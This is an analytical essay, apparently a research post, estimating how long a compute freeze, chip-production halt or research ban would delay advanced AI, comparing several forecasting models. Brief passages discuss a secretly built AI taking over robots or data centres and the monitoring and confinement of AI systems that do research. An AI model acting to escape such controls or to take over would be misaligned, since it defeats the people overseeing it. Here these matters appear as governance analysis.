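AI systems could supply the research labour that hiring can't, but estimates of how much this would help without more compute differ between models. In Kwa's model, whose median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, automation would help only a little if compute were frozen. With values from the middle of his ranges, a 1,000-fold improvement in algorithms would raise the share of research tasks that AI can do from about 38% to 87%. Human researchers would concentrate on the remaining tasks, but total research effort would rise only 1.4-fold, because labour has much less weight than compute in his equation.

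In the AI Futures Model, extra coding labour can raise research effort by at most a factor of 15, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run. Better research taste adds to this by getting more out of each experiment. AI systems could therefore speed up their own improvement in a feedback loop, even on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and his co-authors assume that no such loop begins, and the delays they predict would not apply if one did.

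Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how well labour can replace compute. Kwa uses the Cobb-Douglas form, which multiplies the two inputs after raising each to a power, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. In the AI Futures Model, they are mild complements, which is why it has a ceiling of 15. Kwa argues that the choice hardly affects his results because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the years he models. But he assumes that compute keeps growing. In a long freeze with capable AI assistants, labour could keep growing while compute stayed fixed, and the choice would matter much more.

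The data don't settle which form of the relationship is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two forms to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek covering 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare the results, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the compute.

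### What the models leave out

The AI Futures Model leaves out AI's contribution to designing and producing chips. It also assumes that companies always divide their compute between training, experiments and AI assistants in the same proportions. A company under a compute freeze would have good reason to change those proportions at least once.

All these models treat a better algorithm as equally valuable at every scale, which the experiments by Gundlach's team contradict. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

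capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, after which nobody has enough compute to benefit from further improvements. If compute stopped growing, capability would stop at T², and a system that required more could not arrive during the freeze, however long it lasted.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that a real freeze would work like this. Researchers may have mostly found methods that suit large training runs because they expected ever larger runs. A company that expects ten times as much compute within two years gains little from an algorithm that works best on today's chips. If everyone expected compute to stay fixed for decades, researchers would look for such algorithms, as university laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. In *AI Futures Timelines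 and Takeoff Model*, Eli Lifland similarly notes that the AI Futures Model doesn't let companies with plentiful AI labour switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

If researchers changed direction during a long freeze, past estimates of β and λ would be poor guides to it. Progress might slow sharply in the first years, while researchers still used methods designed for growing compute, and then speed up as they found others. None of the models can produce that pattern from a freeze alone, because in each of them algorithmic progress slows steadily unless growing numbers of people or AI systems make up for the missing compute.

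## Chips: existing stock, better hardware and projects outside the pause

Hardware would change during a compute freeze, though most models treat it as fixed. Factories would keep making better chips unless someone stopped them, and chips that nobody replaced would eventually break. Some chips would also belong to countries or secret projects that ignored the pause.

### Cheaper compute while production continues

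Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. The estimate covers 24 kinds of chip, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. Most of the gain came after mid-2024, when performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Before then it rose by only 6% a year.

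Three years is a short record, and it includes one big jump, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. By Epoch's figures, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, also a rise of 49% a year. Both comparisons use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which chips rarely reach in real work.

Governments would therefore have to decide what to freeze. Training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). At the current rate of improvement, gains in chip performance per dollar account for about a quarter of that growth on a logarithmic scale, and bigger budgets account for most of the rest. If a law froze companies' spending on chips, those gains would eventually still increase training compute by about 49% a year.

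The table shows the resulting wait in years for the earlier example of a 1,000-fold gap. In the last two rows, nobody makes new chips and the existing ones fail at random, after an average of ten years in one row and five in the other.

| Compute available for AI | Algorithms at full speed | Half speed | Quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 49% a year (frozen spending) | 4.6 | 7.3 | 10 |
| Stays constant (compute freeze) | 6.3 | 12.6 | 25 |
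| Shrinks (chips last ten years) | 6.9 | 15 | 40 |
| Shrinks (chips last five years) | 7.7 | 20 | 92 |

Hardware policy makes little difference to the wait for advanced AI unless algorithmic progress slows. If algorithms improved at a quarter of full speed, the wait would be 25 years with compute frozen, but ten years with spending frozen instead.

### If production stops

The evidence on how long chips last is weak. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* said, without giving a source, that most GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, probably break after about five years of use. How long chips last in normal times would also be an uncertain guide to how long they would last in a pause, because companies often retire working chips when newer ones do the same job more cheaply. Owners who couldn't buy replacements would have good reason to run their chips less hard, repair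 them and keep spares.

If chips did last only five years and algorithmic progress fell below about 18% of its usual speed, chips would fail faster than better methods could make up for the loss. On these assumptions, advanced AI would never arrive while the pause lasted.

But the table assumes that training runs shrink in proportion to the total stock of chips, even though the stock is far larger than any single run needs. Epoch's sales data imply that buyers acquired chips equivalent to about 22 million H100s between 2023 and 2025. Completing a run of 10^27 FLOP in a year would take about 80,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, which is less than 0.4% of that total. If chips failed at random after an average of five years, the stock would take 28 years to fall to 80,000. A government that wanted to reach that level immediately would have to destroy more than 99% of the stock.

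This supports Scher and colleagues' argument that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. They are responding to people who say that finding existing chips isn't worth the trouble because new production will soon far exceed the old stock.

The stock is also young, because about 70% of the computing power sold in those three years was sold in 2025. If most chips last about five years, instead of failing at random, a halt to production in 2027 would have little effect on the stock until around 2030, when it would begin to shrink sharply over a few years. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* suggested reducing the stock faster with programmes that buy chips back and either destroy them or move them to other work, such as scientific simulation.

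For the first several years, a halt to chip production would work much like an ordinary compute freeze. Companies would lose experiment compute before they lost the ability to do a large training run, because they could gather their surviving chips in one place.

### Rebuilding a dismantled industry

Dismantling the factories as well would prevent anyone from quickly replacing chips that failed or that governments destroyed. The MIRI team estimates that a country might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure.

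Few companies can design or manufacture these chips. *Introducing Plan A* lists Nvidia and Huawei among the designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the manufacturers. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues. This concentration would make the industry easier to dismantle, because inspectors would have few sites to deal with. It would also slow rebuilding, because no factories would survive elsewhere to buy from or copy.

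China's attempt to build its own lithography machines is the closest thing to a test. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML makes them. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, relying on reports by Reuters and The Economist, said China's effort began in about 2019. Former ASML engineers reportedly completed a prototype in 2025. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip, and the government's target for that was 2028. If China meets the target, the project will have taken about nine years.

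A country starting after a worldwide dismantling would probably find it harder than the Chinese team did, because that team had experienced engineers, state support and access to parts of a working supply chain. Lithography is also only one part of making a modern chip. The whole process takes thousands of steps, and nearly all of them have to work. If each of 1,000 steps succeeded 99.9% of the time, 37% of the chips would work. If each succeeded 99% of the time, about one chip in 23,000 would work.

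But the country would know that the process can work, and it could start with older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. The commenter thought these would be easier to build, though still fairly difficult. Chips made with them would be slower and use more power, but a government that cared enough could accept those drawbacks.

A rebuilt chip industry also wouldn't need to be as large as today's. Epoch's data imply that manufacturers sold about 130,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2023, compared with more than five million in the last quarter of 2025. At the early 2023 rate, factories could supply the 80,000 chips for a 10^27-FLOP run in about two months. The time to rebuild therefore depends mostly on how long it takes to produce the first good chips.

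A decade is thus a reasonable estimate for a determined major power. A participant in the same discussion suggested 10 to 20 years, which is plausible if the knowledge really disappears. Both estimates assume thorough dismantling. A country that kept a few lithography machines in storage could skip the slowest part of rebuilding.

### How a compute cap erodes

MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents would gradually become less restrictive as methods improved. Scher and colleagues give the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of that speed would perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year.

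Suppose a dangerous system would take 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods. It would fit within that limit once methods had become 5,000 times more efficient. The table shows how many years this would take, and does the same for a home computer with a tenth of an H100's performance.

| Hardware running for one year | Algorithms at full speed (threefold a year) | Half speed | Quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
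| 16 H100-equivalents | 7.8 | 16 | 31 |
| 16 of the latest chips, improving 49% a year | 5.7 | 9 | 13 |
| Home computer, no better chips | 12 | 25 | 49 |
| Home computer, improving 49% a year | 9 | 14 | 20 |

The first two rows show why the wording of the limit matters. A limit of 16 chips of any kind would loosen with each new generation. MIRI's limit is in H100-equivalents, so a faster chip counts as several. Better hardware would still weaken this limit, because more people could afford the permitted amount. If prices kept falling at Epoch's rate, the 16 H100-equivalents that cost about $500,000 in 2025 would cost around $9,000 in 2035.

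Some people expect a cap to fail sooner. One forum participant argued that even if governments halted large training runs and large data centre construction worldwide, AI capable of improving itself would come within reach of small private data centres within ten years, then home servers, and finally personal computers. The last row of the table gives almost exactly the same timing, but only if algorithms progress at full speed and chips keep improving. If algorithms progress at half speed, it takes 14 years, or 25 if chips also stop improving.

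The forecast also depends on how much compute the system needs. If it would take 10^30 FLOP with today's methods instead of 10^27, a home computer would need about 14 years at full speed with improving chips, 22 at half speed and 30 at quarter speed. With no improvement in chips, the figures would be 19, 37 and 75 years. *Introducing Plan A* expects academic-grade hardware to become a pressing problem within a few decades, which fits the middle of this range better than the ten-year forecast does.

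For a system that already exists, however, the time could be much shorter. At Scher's catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, a 5,000-fold gain takes three years. Anyone who had a copy of an advanced model could also improve it without repeating the original training run. The draft agreement therefore sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before it took effect. Sixteen H100s would reach that ceiling in about six months.

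Governments can lower a cap after setting it. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Regular reductions could keep pace with better methods for a while, but the cap would eventually cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

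### Countries outside the pause

A country that didn't join the pause would face none of these limits. MIRI estimates that an outsider would reach the frontier about six months into a US-only pause, or a couple of years into a US–China pause without wider enforcement.

Such a pause would delay advanced AI by at least those periods, provided the outsider moves no faster than the leader would have. In the worked example, advanced AI is 2.8 years away without a pause. If a Chinese company caught up in six months and then advanced as fast as the American leader would have, it would get there in 3.3 years. If it advanced at half that speed after catching up, it would take about six years in total, a delay of a little over three years. If it took two years to catch up and then advanced at half speed, the delay would be nearly five years.

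An outsider may slow down after catching up, because it could no longer learn from a leader's new models and would have to work out the next steps itself. If it also had fewer chips, it could run fewer experiments. But it might respond to a foreign pause by investing more, and it could attract researchers who wanted to continue their work.

Access to chips makes the biggest difference to how much developers outside the pause can do. *Introducing Plan A* treats countries other than the United States and China as able to do little with AI on their own, whereas MIRI expects another developer to catch up in a couple of years. The two views may differ mainly because Plan A assumes that the two governments control the supply of new chips, while MIRI's estimate is for a deal that nobody enforces elsewhere, in which a third country might keep buying them. MIRI's full agreement would close this loophole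 with export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them, followed by sanctions and stronger measures if necessary.

### Secret projects

A government could also join the pause and secretly break it. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, even if the government planned it competently in advance. In one branch of its scenario *AI 2040 Plan A*, a Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. One of the authors, replying to a question, compared this with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research and development.

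The equivalent of 500,000 H100s is still a lot of compute by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, only three times as much. The secret project could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about two months. The project would be slow because the scenario's frontier in 2030 is far beyond today's, and because it would have little compute for experiments.

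The commenter who had asked the question found the forecast baffling. In the commenter's reading, the secret project reaches TED-AI in 2043 and superintelligence in 2044. Yet the pause begins in 2030, when unrestricted development would have produced superintelligence about a year later. The commenter asked why one year of work should take the secret project more than ten, especially when Plan A makes AI research public and the project could read all of it. The author answered that compute is a key driver of progress and the project would have very little.

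The forum analysis of a tenfold cut in compute, which uses the AI Futures Project's own framework, can be used to check this answer. With the same parameter values, its formula implies that a 30-fold cut would slow progress by a factor of about 13. One year of work would then take about 13 years, which would bring the project to 2043. Both calculations make similar assumptions about research and compute, so their agreement shows that the forecast follows from those assumptions but is not independent evidence for it.

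The commenter's point about public research is a serious objection to the formula's assumption that the project must discover its own methods. If the project did no research and used only what others published, better methods would have to make up for its 30-fold shortage of compute and replace the last year of normal progress, worth another factor of 12 in the worked example. That would take about five years if public algorithms improved at full speed, 11 at half speed and 21 at quarter speed. The forecast is therefore too slow if Plan A fails to restrain algorithmic progress, but reasonable if progress slows to half its usual speed or less. The author acknowledged that leaks matter and gave them as a main reason Plan A relies more on growing compute than on new algorithms.

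Chip failures could slow a secret project further. If its chips lasted five years on average and it couldn't replace them, random failures would leave it with about 37,000 of the original 500,000 after 13 years. The participant who suggested the five-year lifetime also made this argument, and thought there was a more than 70% chance that espionage would uncover a secret project.

The scenario also says that a secret project would probably fail or be discovered. One author put the chance that it would reach TED-AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%, compared with about 50% that the deal would collapse or weaken badly by then. The authors had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

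Dismantling the chip industry would change both how fast a secret project could advance and what it could gain. One author imagined a secret project in such a world with 100,000 GPUs, which made its algorithms ten to 100 times more efficient between 2030 and 2040, or 21% to 42% of the usual threefold yearly pace. The author worried that such a project could gain a decisive advantage when nobody else had much compute, whereas the same number of chips would matter little under Plan A. The participant who had proposed the dismantling disagreed, arguing that there would be few robots or data centres for a secretly built AI to take over, and that building new ones would attract attention.

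## Research restrictions, and AI systems that do research

Algorithmic progress depends on research labour as well as chips, because someone has to decide what to try on the chips. A pause can reduce that labour by keeping people from doing certain kinds of work, but AI systems can replace it if the rules still allow their use in research.

### MIRI's case for restricting research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they give three reasons for including it in their draft agreement. Steady efficiency gains would gradually weaken any limit on hardware. A sudden gain like the transformer could weaken it with little warning. Researchers might also get an approach other than deep learning to work, and it would probably need far less compute, so the hardware limits would do little to stop it.

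Under the draft, an international body would sort restricted research into controlled work, which governments would monitor, and prohibited work, which they would have to stop. The restricted areas include better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train models outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Inspectors would interview people who used to do it, track where they now work and place auditors in some organisations.

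The MIRI team argues that this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Contributor lists for six leading models total 2,708 names, from which the team estimates that the top companies have about 5,000 researchers. A few hundred may be critical. The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget. By broader measures, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the basics.

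A law that removed most of the 5,000 researchers would slow progress less than proportionally. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from Forethought, assumes that the speed of research rises with the number of researchers to the power of 0.3. Under that assumption, a tenfold cut in researchers would halve the speed, and a hundredfold cut, from 5,000 to 50 working in secret, would reduce it to a quarter.

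If a compute freeze alone held s at 0.5, the wait would be 12.6 years, as in the worked example. Cutting the number of researchers by 90% would raise the wait to 25 years, and a 99% cut would raise it to 50. The exponent is largely a judgement, and the paper's range for it is 0.15 to 0.6, so the wait after a 99% cut could be anywhere from 25 to 200 years.

A ban might slow research more than these figures imply, because the few researchers who continued could not publish, recruit openly or learn from colleagues elsewhere. But a government running a secret project would choose the best researchers it could find, so losing the other 99% might matter less.

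### What earlier restrictions show

Governments and scientists have restricted research before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private company produces it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets US agencies order inventors not to publish or use their own inventions, and agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography. Export rules also treated cryptography as a military technology until 1996. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines against the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources).

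Scher and colleagues cite these cases as precedents for their rules but don't estimate how much any of them slowed its field. That would be hard to estimate from these cases. Nuclear secrecy came with controls on uranium and plutonium, so the slow spread of the bomb may owe more to scarce materials than to secret knowledge. The cryptography rules held back companies while government agencies continued their own work. The Asilomar guidelines ruled out certain experiments and left the rest of the field open.

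MIRI's proposal would require more than any of these, because governments would also have to stop a line of research in their own laboratories. Precedent therefore gives some reason to think that governments could pass and enforce such rules, but it doesn't provide a value for s.

### Advanced AI that needs little compute

Steven Byrnes, whose low estimate of algorithmic progress came up earlier, thinks hardware limits target the wrong research. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that large language models will never become superintelligent and that a different kind of learning algorithm will. His evidence that one exists is the human brain, whose design has to fit in a fairly small genome. People with that one design invented farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns.

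Byrnes guesses that training human-level AI with the right algorithm would take about one gaming graphics card. He expects superintelligence would take zero to 30 more person-years of work once the new approach produced something impressive. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then build it.

If a home computer has a tenth of an H100's performance, as in the earlier calculation, it could perform about 10^21 FLOP in a year. That is roughly a tenth of the amount at which MIRI's draft starts to require monitoring. The claim is extreme, but a weaker version would also cause problems for the draft's limits. Forethought's paper cites an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, which is the draft's threshold for a ban. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore be trained at about the draft's limit.

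Byrnes thinks progress towards such an algorithm depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code online. He considers regulating them so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He adds that campaigns against large language models may even help these researchers, because they can present their own work as the safer alternative.

The usual reply is that most measured progress has depended on scale, as the MIT experiments suggest. One commenter on his essay added that several newer designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which could mean they share a limit only more compute can overcome. This is good evidence about the methods researchers have found so far. It is much weaker evidence about an algorithm nobody has found, and the brain does seem to learn from far less data than a language model.

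Still, an algorithm can exist without being close to discovery. Byrnes acknowledges that people have searched for this one for decades and spent billions of dollars. He estimates, with little confidence, that it will arrive in "probably 5–25 years". Another commenter suggested that the search might now go faster because a training run with about as much computation as a human lifetime costs around $200,000 and might cost $30,000 in five years. If that is right, a pause that stopped chips from getting cheaper would slow even this kind of research a little.

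The formula for the wait works poorly for this possibility, because the breakthrough would make the remaining gap irrelevant. A yearly risk is easier to reason about. If such a discovery has a 5% chance of happening each year, it has a 64% chance of happening within 20 years, whatever governments do about chips. If a research ban cut the yearly chance to 1%, the 20-year chance would be 18%. Someone who takes Byrnes's view seriously should therefore care much more about the research ban than about the compute cap, even if the ban is harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues admit that work on alternative approaches might involve only a few people with ordinary computers, and that inspectors could miss it.

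### Publishing research instead

Plan A comes close to the opposite policy. Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that its first principle is buying time and its second is total research transparency. AI companies currently keep their discoveries secret to stay ahead of one another. If rivals could see each discovery immediately, a company would gain less from making it and have less reason to fund the research. Governments could also see dangerous lines of research early and agree to ban them.

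The AI Futures Project wants transparency mainly in the hope that outside experts will help governments and companies make better decisions about safety, rather than as a way to slow research. It accepts that publication helps secret projects. It very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, compared with 47% if auditors filtered what left the data centres and 14% if researchers had to stay inside the data centres.

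The secret project discussed earlier would need 11 years if public algorithms improved at half speed and it could use all of them. If it relied on leaks alone and got 67% of that progress, it would need 16 years. If it got only 14%, it would need more than 75 years and would do better to rely on its own research.

Commenters on the group's announcement doubted that openness would slow AI development. One argued that AI has advanced largely because researchers gave their ideas away, most famously in the 2017 transformer paper, and that governments should restrict publication instead. Another thought companies would still pay for research to be first. A third imagined regulators trying to decide whether a foreign company's new training data had made its model dangerously capable, while companies and academics complained to them about everything else. This commenter guessed that rules on algorithms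 could slow progress by a factor of two at most.

If publication were restricted, with American and Chinese officials stationed in each other's laboratories and sharing the results with nobody else, both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm, and each could use it in secret. Kokotajlo also worries that limits on what researchers may say would damage public debate about AI risks.

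Transparency could raise or lower s overall, because weaker profits would lower it and faster sharing of ideas would raise it. Any slowing under Plan A will probably come mostly from the bans that governments agree on after seeing the research.

### AI systems as researchers

Cutting the number of human researchers by 99% would achieve little if each remaining researcher could direct a hundred AI systems as capable as a human researcher. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models. This seemed fairly safe in August 2025, when models, according to Scher and colleagues, didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much.

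Even then, according to the same paper, some major technology companies claimed that AI was writing a substantial fraction of their code. AI could do a large share of the work without making research much faster. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, one step after another, research would go only a third faster.

By the same arithmetic, AI must do half the work to double the speed of research, and 90% to make it ten times faster. Research could therefore accelerate abruptly as AI takes over the last human tasks, even if its share of the work grows smoothly.

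Forethought's paper examines what happens after that point. It assumes that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that every system is as capable as that person but thinks 30 times as fast. In the paper's model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Thinking 30 times as fast makes progress 5.5 times as fast, and the two together make it 15 times as fast.

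In surveys, AI researchers gave answers equivalent to 10-fold and 28-fold, depending on how the question was worded. The paper uses a cautious median of 8-fold, with a range of 2-fold to 32-fold.

### Whether progress would sustain itself

The first burst of progress might fade as improvements became harder to find, or each improvement might produce AI researchers good enough to find the next one faster. Forethought's model of this uses Jones's equation again, with research effort split into labour L and experiment compute C:

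dS/dt ∝ (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the quality of AI software, and α is the weight of labour in research. As before, λ measures the returns to research effort and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Once AI does the research, L rises in proportion to S, because better software means more and better AI researchers on the same chips. If C is constant, as in a compute freeze, the growth rate of software changes in proportion to S^(λα − β). Forethought defines

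r = λα / β

The parameter r is the number of times software doubles when the total research labour spent on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

The paper's median estimate is 1.2, which it reaches in several steps.

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Efficiency in image recognition doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper to run | 2.8 |
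| Fine-tuning and similar methods improve models after their main training | 4 |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The paper gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and a chance of about 60% that progress accelerates. Several steps in the estimate are little more than guesses, and changing one of them can move r across the threshold for acceleration. Without the adjustment for fine-tuning, for example, r is about 0.8.

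The fifth step multiplies r by 9/16, because efficiency at a fixed level of capability has improved at 9/16 of the usual rate. Forethought's later figures for text prediction at constant compute suggest a factor of about one half, or one tenth without another advance comparable to the transformer. A factor of one half makes r 1.05, while one tenth makes it about 0.2, in which case AI researchers on frozen hardware would quickly run out of good ideas.

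Cunningham and colleagues estimate that λ/β is about 1, which gives a similarly close result. If labour has a weight of one half, r is 0.5. The second step of the table doubles r because AI researchers would also become more capable, which brings it to 1.

Governments don't need to wait for this to be settled before deciding on a pause, because progress can still be very fast for a while if r is slightly below 1. The paper estimates that the worked example's gap of 1,000 equals about three years of AI progress at recent rates. It gives about a 60% chance that AI systems doing the research would make that much progress within a year of full automation with no additional compute, and about a 40% chance that they would do so within four months.

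The next table applies the model's equations to the same gap, with middle values for everything except r and the initial speedup.

| r at full automation | Twofold initial speedup | Eightfold | 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 years | 2.2 years | 7 months |
| 1.2 | 2.4 years | 7 months | 2 months |
| 2.4 | 13 months | 3 months | Under a month |

At 0.4, the bottom of the paper's range, the gap would take centuries to close even with an eightfold initial speedup. The model may also overestimate the pace of progress, because weaker AI systems will have found the easier improvements before full automation, which would leave less for their successors to find. However, a version of the model that allows for this gives much the same result.

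### The compute bottleneck

The main objection to this forecast is that AI researchers would need to run experiments, and experiments need chips. Epoch AI has put the objection in economic terms, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines it in detail. The argument uses a standard formula for combining two inputs, here with equal weights:

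speed = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how easily labour can substitute for compute. If ρ is negative, the L^ρ term shrinks towards zero as labour increases, so the speed cannot rise above a ceiling set by the amount of compute.

| ρ | Maximum speed of software progress (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 0 | No limit |

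Economists have estimated a ρ of about −0.4 for American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could speed up software progress to only about six times today's pace. Epoch AI concluded that an acceleration based on software alone would end after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

Forethought doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply. The estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers rather than cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. Over longer periods, businesses also find new ways to use whatever is plentiful, which moves ρ closer to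 zero.

Better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so researchers have been able to run fewer experiments close to that size. Algorithms have kept improving anyway, which weakens the objection that only experiments of that size matter and that their number is fixed.

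That last point is less reassuring than it looks, because the absolute size of experiments kept growing over the same decade, and a freeze would end that growth. The MIT results suggest that the scale of training may matter even if the number of large experiments doesn't.

The Forethought note estimates that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that a bottleneck appears only after AI has multiplied research labour many times. It gives a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year on existing hardware. In the AI Futures Model, extra coding labour can speed up research by a factor of 15 at most, which implies a somewhat tighter limit.

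AI systems that do research could make a pause far shorter than its designers expected, even if a compute bottleneck prevented runaway progress. In the strictest version of the earlier models, with diminishing returns and no growth in compute or staff, closing the 1,000-fold gap took 40 years. If AI systems doing research kept progress at six times its normal speed for each stage of the field, closing the gap would take less than seven years. If the speedup were limited to two times, it would take 20 years.

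### Pausing before or after automation

In the basic formula, s ran from 0 to 1 because nobody expected a pause to speed up research. With AI systems that do research, s can exceed 1. If they keep working during a freeze and close the 1,000-fold gap in seven months instead of 6.3 years, s is about ten. A research ban would lower s, but a ban that applies only to people can't lower it much once AI does most of the research.

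Governments would then have to control what existing models do as well as which new ones companies train, which is harder. Training today's models takes much faster connections between chips than running them, so inspectors can rule out large training runs by limiting those connections. The same limits wouldn't stop a permitted model from designing a better algorithm, and inspectors would have to monitor the requests people send to tell that apart from ordinary programming. Plan A would confine AI systems that do AI research to special data centres with detailed logs. Scher and colleagues warn that verification will get harder the longer AI advances before an agreement, and might become impossible.

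Reducing the number of chips would slow progress even after AI systems take over research, because those systems run on the same hardware as their experiments. But if research is already fully automated when a compute freeze begins, and the rules still allow existing models to do research, the 8 to 25 years estimated for a gap of 1,000 could shrink to a few years or even a few months.

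## How figures of 15 to 30 years and more are reached

Some people expect a pause to delay advanced AI by 15 to 30 years or more. They rarely show a calculation, so the best way to test their figures is to work out what would have to be true for them to be right.

### The 15-to-30-year estimate

The estimate of 15 to 30 years comes from a commenter in the July 2026 discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. The commenter works at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, and had spent months on *AI 2040*, but favoured a variant of Plan A. In this variant, governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute instead of building many data centres, and would let algorithms keep improving. The commenter expected the shortage of compute to slow algorithmic progress substantially, and thought this alone would often delay advanced AI by 15 to 30 years.

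The comment gives no starting date, milestone or speed, but it does describe a delay, which comes on top of the wait without a pause. In the worked example, where advanced AI is 2.8 years away without a pause, a delay of 15 to 30 years means a total wait of 18 to 33 years. For a compute freeze to cause this, s would have to be between 0.35 and 0.19, meaning that the freeze would remove 65% to 81% of the usual speed of algorithmic progress. That is a larger slowdown than the middle of the plausible range, but not an absurd one.

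### Where quarter speed comes from

More of the reasoning appears in another 2026 forum discussion, about halting data centre construction. A participant guessed that around half of algorithmic progress, or a bit more, results from growth in hardware, and that without this growth progress would run at about a quarter of its usual speed. A reply credits the guess to Habryka, presumably Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, so this guess and the 15-to-30-year estimate may reflect a single view.

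The comment leaves out a step between a half and a quarter. Growing compute supplies roughly half of all progress, and better algorithms supply the other half. A freeze removes the first half. If half of algorithmic progress also depends on growing compute, the freeze removes that too, leaving a quarter of all progress. The growth rates in the worked example give 22%, because algorithms supply slightly less than half of the total.

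At quarter speed, three years of progress take 12 years, a delay of nine. The AI Futures Model gives a similar slowdown in the run where the automated coder arrives in 2039. Neither result is close to 30 years.

At quarter speed, the delay is three times the wait without a pause. That is 15 to 30 years if advanced AI is otherwise five to ten years away, but only three years if it is one year away. The estimate of 15 to 30 years is therefore hard to apply to the *AI 2040* scenario, where the pause takes full effect in 2030, about a year before unrestricted development would have produced superintelligence.

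If governments started that late, they would have to cut compute as well as freeze it. In the forum analysis described earlier, progress is 3.5 to eight times slower after a tenfold cut than under a freeze. Four years under a freeze would therefore become 14 to 32 years, close to the Lightcone commenter's range. Four years is probably an overestimate, though, because algorithmic progress slows only gradually during a freeze, and quarter speed is its average over the first 12 years.

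### From ten years to thirty

The next table starts from a freeze with a gap of 1,000 and algorithms improving at half speed, which delays advanced AI by just under ten years. Each row changes one assumption and gives the value that would produce a longer delay.

| Assumption changed | 15-year delay | 30-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining gap | 39,000 (4.3 years away without a pause) | 1.5 billion (8.5 years away) |
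| Largest permitted training run | 17 times smaller | 66,000 times smaller |
| Diminishing returns, replacing the constant half speed | β of 0.26 | β of 0.39 |
| Number of researchers | 68% fewer | 96% fewer |

The last row uses Forethought's exponent of 0.3 for the number of researchers.

An estimate of 15 years requires no extreme assumptions. Reaching 30 years through a smaller training limit alone is harder, because the cap would have to be 66,000 times below the frontier, far stricter than MIRI's. Diminishing returns make 30 years easier to reach. The β needed is 0.39, slightly below the 0.43 implied by the AI Futures Project's growth rates, but the calculation also requires that neither new staff nor AI systems add to research effort during the freeze.

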